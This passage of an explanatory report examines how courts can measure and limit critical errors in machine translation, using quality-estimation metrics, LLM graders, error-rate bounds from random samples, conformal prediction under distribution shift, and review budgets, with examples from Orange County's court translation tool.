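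None of these signals would help if the error occurred before translation. Suppose the statement was handwritten and the software that read the page mistook *budam* for *budem*. "We were at home" would then be a correct translation of the wrong text, so comparing the translation with that text would not reveal the error.

### High correlation can hide critical errors

Researchers usually test a scorer by comparing its scores with people's ratings. In a common method called direct assessment, three or more people rate each translation from 0 to 100, and the average counts as the true score. With n translations and a difference dᵢ between the two ranks of translation i, Spearman's rank correlation is

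ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the scorer catches the worst errors. Suppose that 5 of 100 translations contain critical errors and that people rate those five lowest. A scorer puts the other 95 in exactly the right order but puts the five bad ones at the top. Each of the five is 95 places off and each of the others is 5 places off, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × (5 × 95² + 95 × 5²) / (100 × 9,999) = 0.71.

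A correlation of 0.71 would be a good result for a low-resource language, but an office that reviewed the 20 lowest-scoring letters would find none of the critical errors.

The ratings may also give critical errors too little weight. Raters who see "We were at home that night" may take off only a few points for the pronoun, and a scorer that predicted their ratings perfectly would do the same. To measure how well a scorer catches critical errors, researchers need qualified reviewers to mark such errors in real translations. Researchers can then count how many of these errors the scorer flags and how many acceptable translations it flags by mistake.

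### Scorers on unfamiliar text

The main difficulty with trained scorers is that distribution shift can affect them as well as the translation model. A translation model may fail on Mam because it was trained on little Mam text, and a scorer trained on equally little may not detect the failure.

In 2022, organizers at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, wrote that metrics fine-tuned on human ratings were "not only better, but also robust to different domains". *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim on biomedical abstracts, using about 25,000 ratings by linguists with medical experience of translations in 11 language directions. Most of the ratings used to train the metrics came from earlier WMT contests, where the same domains, such as news, often return.

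Some collections are harder to score than others, so Zouhar and colleagues measured how much better each metric did than simple overlap scores such as BLEU. For metrics trained on human ratings, this advantage was much smaller on biomedical text than on WMT text, and sometimes negative. Metrics that used a language model but were not trained on WMT ratings had no such gap.

COMET, a trained metric that compares a translation with both the source and a reference, still agreed best with human ratings on the biomedical text. Further training on biomedical ratings raised its Kendall correlation, which compares translations two at a time, from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with about 6,000. Before the extra training, COMET ordered about 64% of pairs the way people did, ignoring ties, and afterwards it ordered about 66% that way. The study did not measure how well COMET detects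 critical errors.

Recent work still finds that unfamiliar domains are a problem for quality estimation. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, argues that they are an even greater problem for quality estimation than for translation, because scorers depend on scarce human ratings. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, tested two scorers on interface text, technical documents and other specialized material from the translation company LILT, where they did the work. For machine translations that a person had corrected, they checked whether each scorer preferred the corrected version. COMETKiwi did only slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4.1, used as a grader, did worse, although both had done well on WMT data. Some of the corrections were a matter of taste, so no scorer could be expected to get every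 pair right.

The grader was much better than COMETKiwi at a different task, rating translations of different sentences on a single scale, as professional translators had done. This is closer to what the court office needs, because the office has one translation of each letter and wants to know which letters to check first. So a scorer that is good at choosing between two versions of the same sentence may be the wrong choice for sorting a month's mail.

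Two examples from *LocQE* would matter in court documents. In one, an English sentence contained a blank to fill in, and COMETKiwi scored a German translation that filled the blank with an invented word higher (84.2) than one that kept it (78.9). In the other, it gave nearly the same score to a correct translation of a seven-digit number (85.9) and an incorrect one (85.6). Court forms often contain blanks, and a wrong digit in a case number can send a document to the wrong file.

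Hämmerl and colleagues trained COMETKiwi further on 10,000 to 20,000 examples made from corrected translations. It then scored the corrected version above the original 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the data and the training method. On a test of errors such as wrong numbers and missing spaces, this training, combined with a change that let the model process extra spaces, raised its accuracy from 45% to 64%. Adding training examples with such errors planted in them raised it to 90%. The office could do something similar for Spanish if it kept its reviewers' corrections, but it is unlikely to collect thousands of corrected letters in Mam.

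Combining several metrics may not solve the problem either. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Finn Schmidt and colleagues in which people's rating errors were independent but metrics' errors tended to be correlated. Averaging several people's ratings therefore cancels out many of their errors, while averaging several metrics may leave in the errors they share.

### Language models as graders

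A language model can grade translations without further training, which makes it attractive for languages with few human-rated translations. *When LLMs Struggle* (Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters: Gemma-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The models graded translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, and from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala into English. The study measured how well their scores correlated with average human ratings.

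OpenChat outperformed the other models when they got only instructions, but its best rank correlations ranged from 0.62 for Estonian to 0.15 for Telugu. For Sinhala, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.48 after further training on rated translations. A version of COMETKiwi trained on the same languages reached 0.70 for Sinhala, but the best trained scorer for Telugu reached only 0.36. Trained scorers did better overall, though not in every setting.

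Sindhujan and colleagues suggest one reason is that language models split Tamil and Telugu words into many more fragments than English words, which may make it harder to match meanings between languages. They also examined the 100 English–Tamil translations on which OpenChat's scores differed most from human scores. Wrong terms accounted for 26% of the problems in these translations, names and other entities for 17%, and missing information for 12%, all of which are serious problems in a legal document. The researchers excluded replies that contained no score from the correlations.

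All four models are now old. *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Patil Gurav, Ranu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, used newer ones. It covers translation of healthcare, legal, tourism and general text from English into Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati. The legal text consists of contracts, policy excerpts and official notices, translated only into Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati.

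The closed models, available only through the vendor's service, were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models, which anyone can download, were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model graded translations in three ways: with an instruction alone, with up to five graded examples, and with examples plus guidelines that explained the scale. For instance, the guidelines defined a score of 0–30 as completely incorrect or misleading.

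Patil Gurav and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to predict ratings, using a method called ALOPE. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the last layers specialize in predicting the next word. ALOPE attaches a small scoring component to an earlier layer, where information about meaning across languages may be clearer. In the legal domain, the best average correlation was 0.43 with an earlier layer and 0.29 with the last one.

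The table shows average rank correlations with human ratings for one closed model, one open model and the trained Llama model at its best setting.

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, instruction only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, examples and guidelines | Gemma 3 27B, instruction only | Gemma 3 27B, examples and guidelines | Llama 3.2 3B with ALOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
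| Healthcare | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Legal | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Tourism | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

(The languages differ between domains, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons within a column.)

For legal text, the closed models did better than the open ones. With only an instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.51, while the four open models ranged from −0.21 to 0.07. Patil Gurav and colleagues recommend a closed model with guidelines where the office can use one, and ALOPE where cost or privacy rules it out. Privacy is a concern with asylum statements.

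However, the closed models were less dependable than this recommendation suggests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received examples without guidelines, its average for legal text fell to −0.04. For Tamil it fell to −0.49, so the model tended to give better translations lower scores. Guidelines improved results for legal text but worsened them for healthcare text. An office would have to test its exact prompt on rated translations in its own languages, and retest if the vendor changed the model.

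The figures also need checking. For the open models given examples but no guidelines, the paper reports almost identical results for legal text and tourism, even though the languages differ. In 8 of the 18 legal results for the Gemini models, two different kinds of correlation differ by exactly 0.150, which is an odd coincidence. The general pattern may still hold, but small differences in these tables are not a sound reason to choose one tool over another.

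The study measured correlation with average ratings, so even the 0.52 for legal text doesn't show how many critical errors the model would catch. It also tested translation out of English, and Sindhujan and colleagues had found higher correlations for translation into English, so graders may do better on the court office's incoming letters than on its replies.

### Detecting hallucinations in translations from Sinhala

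Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a model to mark hallucinated words, which comes closer to detecting critical errors. Nobody had published Sinhala–English translations with the errors marked, so they added errors to correct English translations themselves. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, or had a translation model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness, and they often combined two of these changes. They produced 45,000 examples and used 15,000 of them, half with errors, for the detector.

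The detector reads the Sinhala and the English together and estimates whether each English word is hallucinated. On a test with new source sentences, it reached an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad translation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers replaced each Sinhala source with an unrelated sentence, the AUROC fell to 0.54, which shows that the detector was using the Sinhala and not just looking for odd English.

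They then combined the detector with two of the other signals:

E = w₁ · R + w₂ · C + w₃ · (1 − S),

where R is the share of words the detector marks, C is the translation model's lack of confidence, S is the LaBSE similarity and the weights add up to 1. Alone, lack of confidence and LaBSE each had an AUROC of 0.88. The weights that worked best on separate tuning data were 0.9 for the detector, 0.1 for LaBSE and zero for confidence, and they raised the AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.979.

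Confidence may be more useful on real errors than this result suggests. The researchers had edited the English themselves, so the model was judging sentences it hadn't written. They also cite a 2023 study in which Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues argued that artificial errors differ fundamentally from real hallucinations, and found that a model's own confidence often did about as well as more complex measures.

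Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also had eight openly available systems translate 1,485 Sinhala sentences and ran the detector on the output. The last column shows how many flagged translations were not among the 30% the system was least confident in.

| Translation system | Flagged by the detector | Share of 1,485 | Flagged despite normal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 600M | 51 | 3.4% | 23 |
| NLLB 1.3B | 70 | 4.7% | 29 |
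| mBART-50 (into English only) | 93 | 6.3% | 40 |
| M2M-100 1.2B | 129 | 8.7% | 53 |
| mBART-50 (many directions) | 140 | 9.4% | 53 |
| M2M-100 418M | 253 | 17.0% | 101 |
| mT5, adapted to Sinhala | 329 | 22.2% | 107 |
| OPUS-MT | 433 | 29.2% | 196 |

Nobody checked the translations by hand, so the flags are not confirmed hallucinations. On the artificial test, the detector wrongly flagged about 4.5% of correct translations. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for all 51 flags for NLLB 600M. The higher numbers for OPUS-MT and mT5 probably reflect worse translation, since those systems were also among the least confident.

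False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 translations contain a hallucination. A detector that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest would flag nearly all 20, along with about 44 sound translations. More than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, but reviewing 64 translations is still much less work than reviewing 1,000. Real hallucinations may also be harder to catch than the artificial ones.

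The detector might well miss the "I"/"we" error. The researchers left out pronouns when they swapped subjects and objects, and none of their other edits specifically targeted pronouns. They also didn't label missing words, so the detector wasn't directly trained to spot a dropped "not".

Spoken Sinhala, like Dari, often leaves out subjects and pronouns, and the translator has to add them in English. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that their detector can flag these additions even when they are correct. In an asylum statement, it might therefore flag a correct "I" as well as a wrong "we".

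### Whether a good score predicts a useful translation

In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) tested whether a translation's quality score predicts success at the task the translation is used for. Their first task was counting the people in a text, and they cite news reports of the "I"/"we" error in asylum applications as one reason for choosing it. Each of 360 short English texts described one person, such as an architect who was happy to discuss her career. Four language models translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation.

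If "her" becomes "his" halfway through a translation, the architect seems to be talking about someone else, and the reader counts two people. Each sentence can still be good Arabic or Romanian on its own. The researchers scored the translations with COMET-QE, an earlier relative of COMETKiwi, and compared the scores with the share of correct counts.

EuroLLM 22B had the highest average score across the three languages, 83.4, but readers counted correctly in only 78% of its translations. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower, 82.5, but readers counted correctly in 88%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 77.7 but did about as well as EuroLLM on the count. A buyer who chose EuroLLM for its score would have got nearly twice as many wrong counts as with Gemma. Part of the difference may arise because some languages traditionally allow masculine job titles for women, and readers may interpret these titles differently.

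In the second test, AI agents played Welfare Diplomacy, a negotiation game in which seven countries balance military expansion against the welfare of their people. Four countries communicated in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and a translation model translated messages between them. Across 75 games, COMET-QE scores were only weakly related to how well the countries coordinated.

In 46 messages, the translator turned "disarmament" into "armament", an error particularly relevant to legal use. Games with more of these errors had more failed orders and more conflicts (correlations of 0.32 and 0.34), but the errors had almost no relation to the quality score (0.08). The score fell sharply when a translator added a phrase like "here is the translation", though these additions had no clear relation to the results of the game. These are correlations from games between AI agents, so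 they don't prove that the wrong word caused the conflicts.

Mohammed and colleagues measured success at a task, which is closer than an average rating to the harm that matters in court. But they compared average scores across systems and games, and used only one scorer, so their results don't show how often a low score would have flagged a particular wrong translation.

Reviewers could adapt the counting test for asylum statements. One who reads Dari could list the people, dates, places and negations in the original, and a colleague could make the same list from the English without seeing the first list. The two lists for *ān shab dar khāna budam* would differ on how many people were at home.

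## Checking a local sample and deciding what a person must review

Forecasts, label-free estimates and quality scores all rely on assumptions about how new letters resemble old ones. The court office can replace much of this guesswork with labels by having qualified translators check a random sample of its own letters. It can then put an upper limit on the error rate without knowing how the tool works.

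### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose translators check 60 randomly chosen letters in Dari and find no critical errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no errors in n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would be clean only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of the time. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean sample would occur exactly 5% of the time:

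(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a sample of 60 letters contains no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%. With no errors in 300 letters, it could be as high as about 1%. For 60 letters, the upper bound rises to 7.7% with one error and 10.1% with two.

The office's original test looks less reassuring with bounds added:

| Language | Letters with a critical error | Observed rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
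|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18 of 900 | 2% | 3% |
| Dari | 8 of 80 | 10% | 17% |
| Mam | 6 of 20 | 30% | 51% |

The office can't rule out that half of its Mam translations contain a critical error, and checking more Spanish letters would not change that. It should report the bound next to the rate, because "30%" alone doesn't show how uncertain the error rate for Mam is.

### Drawing the sample

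The bound holds only if the sample is drawn at random from the kind of letter it describes, so the office should draw a separate sample for each combination of language and document type that it plans to translate. A computer should pick the letters at random from a complete list. If a clerk picks them, or takes the first 60 of the month, the sample may contain too many easy ones.

Translators should work from the original page or recording, because if they rely on the software's transcript they will miss errors made before translation. They also need a written definition of a critical error before they start. Ideally, two translators mark each letter separately and a third settles disagreements.

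An office may want to check more of the letters it considers risky. That is fine as long as it corrects for it afterwards. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, did this with machine translations from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Metzger ranked 46,479 translations by a rough risk score, took the riskiest 500 and drew 500 more from each of five larger groups. Of these 3,000 translations, 6.9% had a major error, but risky ones were heavily overrepresented. The correction weights each group by its real size:

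overall rate = Σ (group's share of all translations) × (error rate in the group's sample).

This gives 2.9%. The riskiest 500 translations had an error rate of 28%, compared with 1.4% to 4.6% in the other groups. But they contained only 140 of an estimated 1,363 major errors, so reviewing only that group would have left about 90% of them in place.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Once the office knows roughly how often the tool fails, it has to decide which translations a person must see. The usual rule is a threshold on a quality score. The office uses translations that score above it and withholds the rest until a person has checked them, which is called abstention. Two numbers describe the result:

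coverage = translations used without review / all translations

remaining error rate = critical errors among the translations used / translations used.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the remaining error rate, provided the score is any good.

Suppose the office also starts translating long handwritten statements, which are harder than letters, and has people review the lowest-scored 30% in each language. For the table, we assume reviewers find every critical error in the statements they check.

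| | Spanish | Mam |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 1,000 | 200 |
| With a critical error | 80 (8%) | 80 (40%) |
| Reviewed | 300 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 56 | 28 |
| Errors left | 24 of 700 | 52 of 140 |
| Remaining error rate | 3.4% | 37% |

Picking statements at random would have caught about 24 errors in each language, so the score is a real help in Spanish but nearly useless in Mam. Coverage is 70% in both languages, and the combined remaining error rate of 9% (76 of 840) does not reflect the rate in either one.

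The office could divide the same 360 reviews differently. If people checked all 200 Mam statements, they would catch 80 errors. Using the other 160 reviews on Spanish statements, even ones picked at random, would catch about 13 more, for a total of about 93 instead of 84. This works only if the office can find enough people who read Mam, since a Spanish reviewer cannot check those statements.

It is safer for the office to set a limit on the remaining error rate first and accept whatever coverage follows. If it starts from the staff's available hours instead, the error rate may end up too high. The office also needs enough labeled translations to show that it meets the limit. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 5% of accepted translations contain a critical error, translators must check at least 59 accepted translations and find none. With only 20 labeled letters in Mam, finding no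 critical errors would show only that the rate is at most about 14%. That doesn't meet the 5% limit, so the office should accept no Mam translations without review.

If the office tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps the best, the result will look better than it is. One remedy is to fix the order of testing in advance. The office starts with the strictest threshold that leaves enough labeled examples to test, lowers it step by step, and stops the first time the bound exceeds the limit.

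### One threshold for many languages

A single threshold can also treat languages unequally. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sent 1,000 short requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial services that return a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. The court's sorting tool gives probabilities for its categories in much the same way. A service "handled" a request if it gave its top option a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise passed the request to a person.

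OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. It recognized "hey siri what's the time" correctly in all three languages, with a confidence of 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. Few of the handled requests were wrong. The highest error rate among them, for any language and service, was 8.2%. The cost was unnecessary referrals, which follow from a simple formula:

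share correct but referred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − remaining error rate).

The share of inputs that were classified correctly but still sent to a person was about 22% for English (78% − 59% × 0.949) and 32% for Swahili. In a court, people writing in Swahili would more often wait for a clerk even though the tool had sorted their letter correctly.

The same threshold was much less safe on another task, judging how one sentence relates to another. In Urdu, which had the highest error rate, 29% of the handled cases were wrong. A threshold that works for sorting letters may therefore fail for a different task in the same language.

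Separate thresholds help only if each has enough labels. When Yao and colleagues chose each language's threshold to give a 5% error rate on half of the requests, the rate on the other half averaged just over 5% but exceeded 5% in about half of the tests, as one would expect without a margin for chance. They also tried a stricter procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order. It approved a threshold in more than half of the tests for only two of the three services, and only with at least 300 labels per language.

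### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. (Statisticians call this frequency "coverage" too, but here it will be the "hit rate".) Suppose the office wants a hit rate of at least 90% for its sorting tool. It would take these steps:

1. Set aside 99 letters whose correct categories it knows and which the developer did not use for training.
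2. Give each letter a score of 1 minus the probability that the tool assigned to the correct category. A high score means that the right answer surprised the tool.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 90th. With n letters and a permitted miss rate α, this is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose it is 0.86.
4. For each new letter, keep every category whose score would be at most 0.86, meaning every category with a probability of at least 14%.

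If the tool assigns a new letter probabilities of 80% for "request to postpone", 15% for "new evidence" and 5% for "change of address", the set contains the first two categories and a clerk chooses between them. If the probabilities are 96%, 3% and 1%, the set contains only "request to postpone" and the tool can file the letter by itself.

The guarantee requires the new letter to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 letters are equally likely. The new letter's score is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the right category. The guarantee holds for any classifier, although a poor one will produce large sets.

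*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which applies the method to text classifiers, calls this guarantee marginal because it holds on average and not for each class of input. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, which are the sets of labeled letters used to find the cut-off. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that with 100 calibration examples, a considerable share of predictors have a true hit rate below the promised 90%. With the office's 99 letters, about 6% of calibration samples would give a hit rate below 85%.

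Even with a 90% hit rate, fewer than 90% of the letters the tool files by itself may be in the right category. If half of all letters get a single category, and all the misses are among them, 20% of the automatic decisions will be wrong.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models on multiple-choice questions. The overall hit rate was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But with a 90% target, one model, Qwen, reached only 78% on Arabic surgery questions and 81% on English microbiology questions. The Arabic shortfall, on 128 questions, is too large to be explained by chance.

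The sets were often too large to save much work. Qwen's sets contained an average of 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. The other model, Jais, kept 89% of the options in Arabic, barely fewer than the 90% a random selection would need. It narrowed the answer to one option for only 0.2% of the Arabic questions. A court using such a tool would have the guarantee, but a person would still have to decide nearly every case.

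### Why shift breaks the guarantee, and what can restore it

Photographed letters in Mam are not exchangeable with typed letters in Spanish. If a larger share of the new mail is difficult for the tool, the cutoff will exclude the right category for more than 10% of letters. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* that distribution shift violates the method's central assumption, but the method can be modified if the type of shift is known.

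For covariate shift, the modification, which they credit to a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues, weights each old letter by the same ratio as the label-free estimate of the error rate, w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), known as the likelihood ratio. Suppose 20 of 100 calibration letters are handwritten, but 60% of the new mail is. Each handwritten letter gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each typed one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The office then moves up the sorted scores until it has passed 90% of the total weight instead of 90% of the letters. (The total includes the weight of the new letter, which counts as if its score were the highest.)

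Weighting restores the average guarantee if the weights are correct, but the reweighted sample provides less information. A common measure of its effective size is (Σw)² / Σw², here 100² / 200 = 50, so the 100 letters provide about as much information as 50 would without a shift. In practice the office must also estimate the weights, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. Weighting cannot help if the calibration letters include no handwriting, because there is nothing to weight up. It also cannot help after a change in the law, because the old labels are then wrong.

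Calibrating each language separately addresses a change in the mix of languages. If nothing else has changed, new Dari letters are still exchangeable with old ones, and a cut-off based on Dari alone restores the 90% average within Dari. That cut-off does not guarantee the same average for handwritten Dari letters if the calibration letters were typed. Separate calibration also doesn't make the tool equally useful in every language. When Yao and colleagues built separate sets for each language with gpt-6-luna, English's lead in the share of requests left with a single option grew.

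Results for text under shift vary a lot. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mild case, using sets meant to contain the next word fragment of a text. After calibration on one English collection, the sets contained the correct fragment 89.7% of the time on that collection and 88.4% on another. Recalibrating on the second collection raised the rate there to 90.1% and made the sets smaller. Both collections draw on Wikipedia, so the shift was probably much smaller than one from lawyers' letters to asylum statements.

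Translation has no fixed list of answers, so the office would more likely use a related method that certifies a threshold on a score. When new inputs differ from those used to set the threshold, it can be too strict or too lax. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one collection of multiple-choice questions was so strict on another that it blocked every answer from two of the models. When the researchers applied a threshold from one collection of open questions to another, no answers passed, however many labeled examples from the new collection they added.

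*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) shows the opposite problem with a small language model. The researchers set thresholds using both ordinary and artificially shifted examples, then ran 27 tests on shifted data. With an error limit of 10%, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 7.5% but exceeded the limit in 8 of the 27 tests. Another version, which treated unfamiliar inputs specially, never exceeded a 5% limit because it accepted no answers. With a 20% limit, it exceeded the limit in 12 tests. An office that relied on the average would not know whether its own letters were among the failures until someone labeled some of them.

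### Triage under a fixed review budget

Often an office has too few reviewers for any threshold that would meet its limit, and can only decide which letters they should read first. Metzger's Pali study compared several ways to rank translations by risk without using a human translation. Three language models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3) each translated 15,493 passages into English.

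The best method was to have three models generally regarded as stronger (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) score each translation from 0 to 100, and to average the scores. In the sample of 3,000 translations, reviewing the lowest-scored 10% caught 169 of the 207 major errors, or 81.6%. The remaining 2,700 translations contained 38 major errors, a rate of 1.4%.

But the same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors. For that task they had a published English translation by Bhikkhu Sujato, which they did not have when scoring, but they may still have missed the same mistakes both times. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labeled 500 translations by hand. The lowest-scored 10% of these contained 43 of the 91 major errors, or 47.3%.

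The drop from 81.6% to 47.3% exaggerates the difference. Ten percent of 500 is 50 translations, so even a perfect ranking could have caught only 50 of the 91 errors, or 55%. Metzger had also filled this set with difficult cases. The AUROC, which does not depend on the budget, fell less, from 0.970 to 0.924. With a budget of 20%, the results were as follows:

| Ranking method | Major errors caught, labels from models (3,000 translations) | Major errors caught, labels from Metzger (500 translations) |
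|---|---|---|
| Back-translation into Pali | 67.1% | not reported |
| Rare wording, plus disagreement between translations | 71.0% | not reported |
| Scores from models similar to the translators | 79.2% | 56.0% |
| Scores from stronger models | 94.7% | 73.6% |

Both sets contain more errors than a typical batch of translations, so an office should not expect the same percentages. In a small trial, a version of COMETKiwi, the trained scorer, ranked translations almost at random.

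Rarity of wording is useful because the office can measure it before translating anything. It shows which passages are hard, but not whether a particular translation is wrong. Once Metzger had scores from the stronger models, adding rarity made the ranking worse.

The best results in the table came from graders stronger than the translator, but a court office that already translates with the strongest model it can get has no stronger grader to use. Pali may also be an easy case, because Sujato's translations are freely available online and the graders may have been trained on them. A letter that has just reached the court has no published translation. For Mam, the office would have to repeat the test with its own labels before trusting any such ranking.

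### Orange County's machine drafts

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, has used certified translators to check drafts from CAT, its customized translation tool, and has published some results. According to Cyberjustice's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts*, the court planned three phases of increasing difficulty. It began with educational materials and video scripts, and planned to move on to reports in juvenile cases and then to other documents, including translations into English. The National Center for State Courts adds that the court tracked errors and put disclaimers on translated documents.

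In the first phase, as Runyon explains in *AI in court translation*, certified translators reviewed and scored each output, checking 113 sections from October 2024 to April 2025. In Spanish, 80% needed no changes, 17% needed minor corrections and 3% had major errors. In Vietnamese, the figures were 57%, 39% and 4%. The BLEU overlap scores were almost the same, 66.2 for Spanish and 63.7 for Vietnamese, so they barely reflected how much more correction the Vietnamese needed.

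The shares of major errors are uncertain. Cyberjustice does not give the number of sections per language. If the sections were split about evenly, each share represents about two sections, and the true rate could still be about 11%. That rate may be acceptable for a draft that a translator will correct, but not for one that goes straight to a parent in a custody case.

*Court Application for Translation (CAT)*, by two of the court's senior officers (Sanchez and Howard, 2025), describes a later blind comparison in which a certified Spanish translator rated output from a large language model and from Microsoft's translation service. The language model averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Microsoft's service 2.80. But the scale ran from "incoherent" to "fluent and natural", so a fluent sentence with the wrong date could have scored a 5.

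The second phase began earlier and more broadly than planned. It covered reports for juvenile dependency cases, in which a court decides whether a child needs protection from abuse or neglect. These reports often run to more than 75 pages, and interpreters can spend three to four hours translating one. The court had planned to start in mid-September 2025 with one type of report in one courtroom. Because of what Sanchez and Howard call an interpreter crisis, it introduced the tool on August 21 for all reports in all dependency courtrooms. Sanchez and Howard mention training the tool on sample reports and checking its quality, but they give no error rate for these reports and do not state whether a certified translator reads every report before a family receives it.

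The published error rates were therefore measured on brochures and scripts, while the tool now translates long reports about abuse and neglect. This change in document type calls for a new sample. The crisis also shows a weakness in any plan based on human review, because a shortage of interpreters makes the tool most attractive when the fewest people are available to check it.

### Whether reviewers catch fluent errors

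The numbers above apply only if a reviewer finds every critical error. There seems to be no study of how many fluent errors certified translators miss when they correct machine drafts of court documents. The museum visitors with good Spanish noticed wrong meanings, but each judged only four short messages. A reviewer with an English draft that reads well may check the source less closely on page 70 of a report than on page 1.

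An office could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting 20 known errors in drafts, such as "we" for "I", a missing "not" or a wrong date, and removing any the reviewers miss afterwards. If they find 16, they catch about 80% of such errors. In the Spanish example, they would then catch about 45 of the 56 errors in the 300 reviewed statements. The 11 or so they miss, plus the 24 in the unreviewed pile, would leave about 35 errors.

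A second method needs no planted errors. Two translators check the same drafts separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second translator found 24 of the first one's 40 errors, or 60%, so her 30 errors are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 50. Together they found 46, so about 4 are still in the drafts. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as fluent errors are likely to be.

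### When nobody qualified can review

The office will find no reviewer for some languages. Without a reviewer, it has no labeled sample, so the upper bound on the error rate is 100%, however good the tool may be. It also can't follow a rule that refers letters to a reviewer.

Courts have sometimes relied on whoever was present to interpret. California Rural Legal Assistance describes an eviction case in Los Angeles in which a judicial officer asked a tenant's lawyer to interpret for her client. Both women were ethnically Chinese, and the lawyer had to explain that they shared no language. An office has to test a person's command of both languages and of the subject before counting them as a reviewer, and this includes bilingual relatives.

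*Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), written for the National Center for State Courts, recommends that courts use unreviewed machine translation only for brief, simple exchanges outside the courtroom, such as getting a broad idea of a person's situation and finding out what language help they need. If a letter is in Mam, the office could use a machine translation to guess that the letter concerns a hearing next week, and then arrange an interpreter quickly. The office should not record the translation as what the person said, or refuse a request because of it.

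If the office can't find an interpreter for Mam, even by going through Spanish, it should postpone the decision, at least when a delay would harm the person less than a wrong translation. In an emergency, such as a request for protection from violence, waiting could do more harm. The office may then have to act on an unchecked translation, but it should choose a step it can reverse and keep the original for later review.

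### When to draw a new sample

A sample covers one version of a tool, used on one kind of mail. Spulak advises courts to keep records of inputs and outputs, evaluate their tools regularly and give users a way to file grievances. The records matter most, because without the originals nobody can check past translations.

A small monthly sample can detect a large change but not a small one. Suppose the error rate for Spanish letters is normally 2%, and the office raises an alarm if translators find four or more errors in 60 letters. A false alarm will occur in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 8%, the office has a 72% chance of noticing in the first month. Some events should therefore prompt the office to take a larger new sample at once.

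A vendor may update the model without announcing it, and Yao and colleagues note that the name gpt-6-luna carries no version number. The office can run the same 50 letters through the tool every week and compare the translations with last week's. If many suddenly differ, the model or its settings have probably changed, and earlier bounds no longer apply.

A person should check every letter in a language or dialect that the office has not tested until the sample is large enough to support a bound on the error rate. The same applies to new document types, such as dictated statements.

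After the law changes, the office must discard the affected labels for its sorting tool. Its translations may be less affected, but the office should check a separate sample of those containing new names for offices, forms or procedures.

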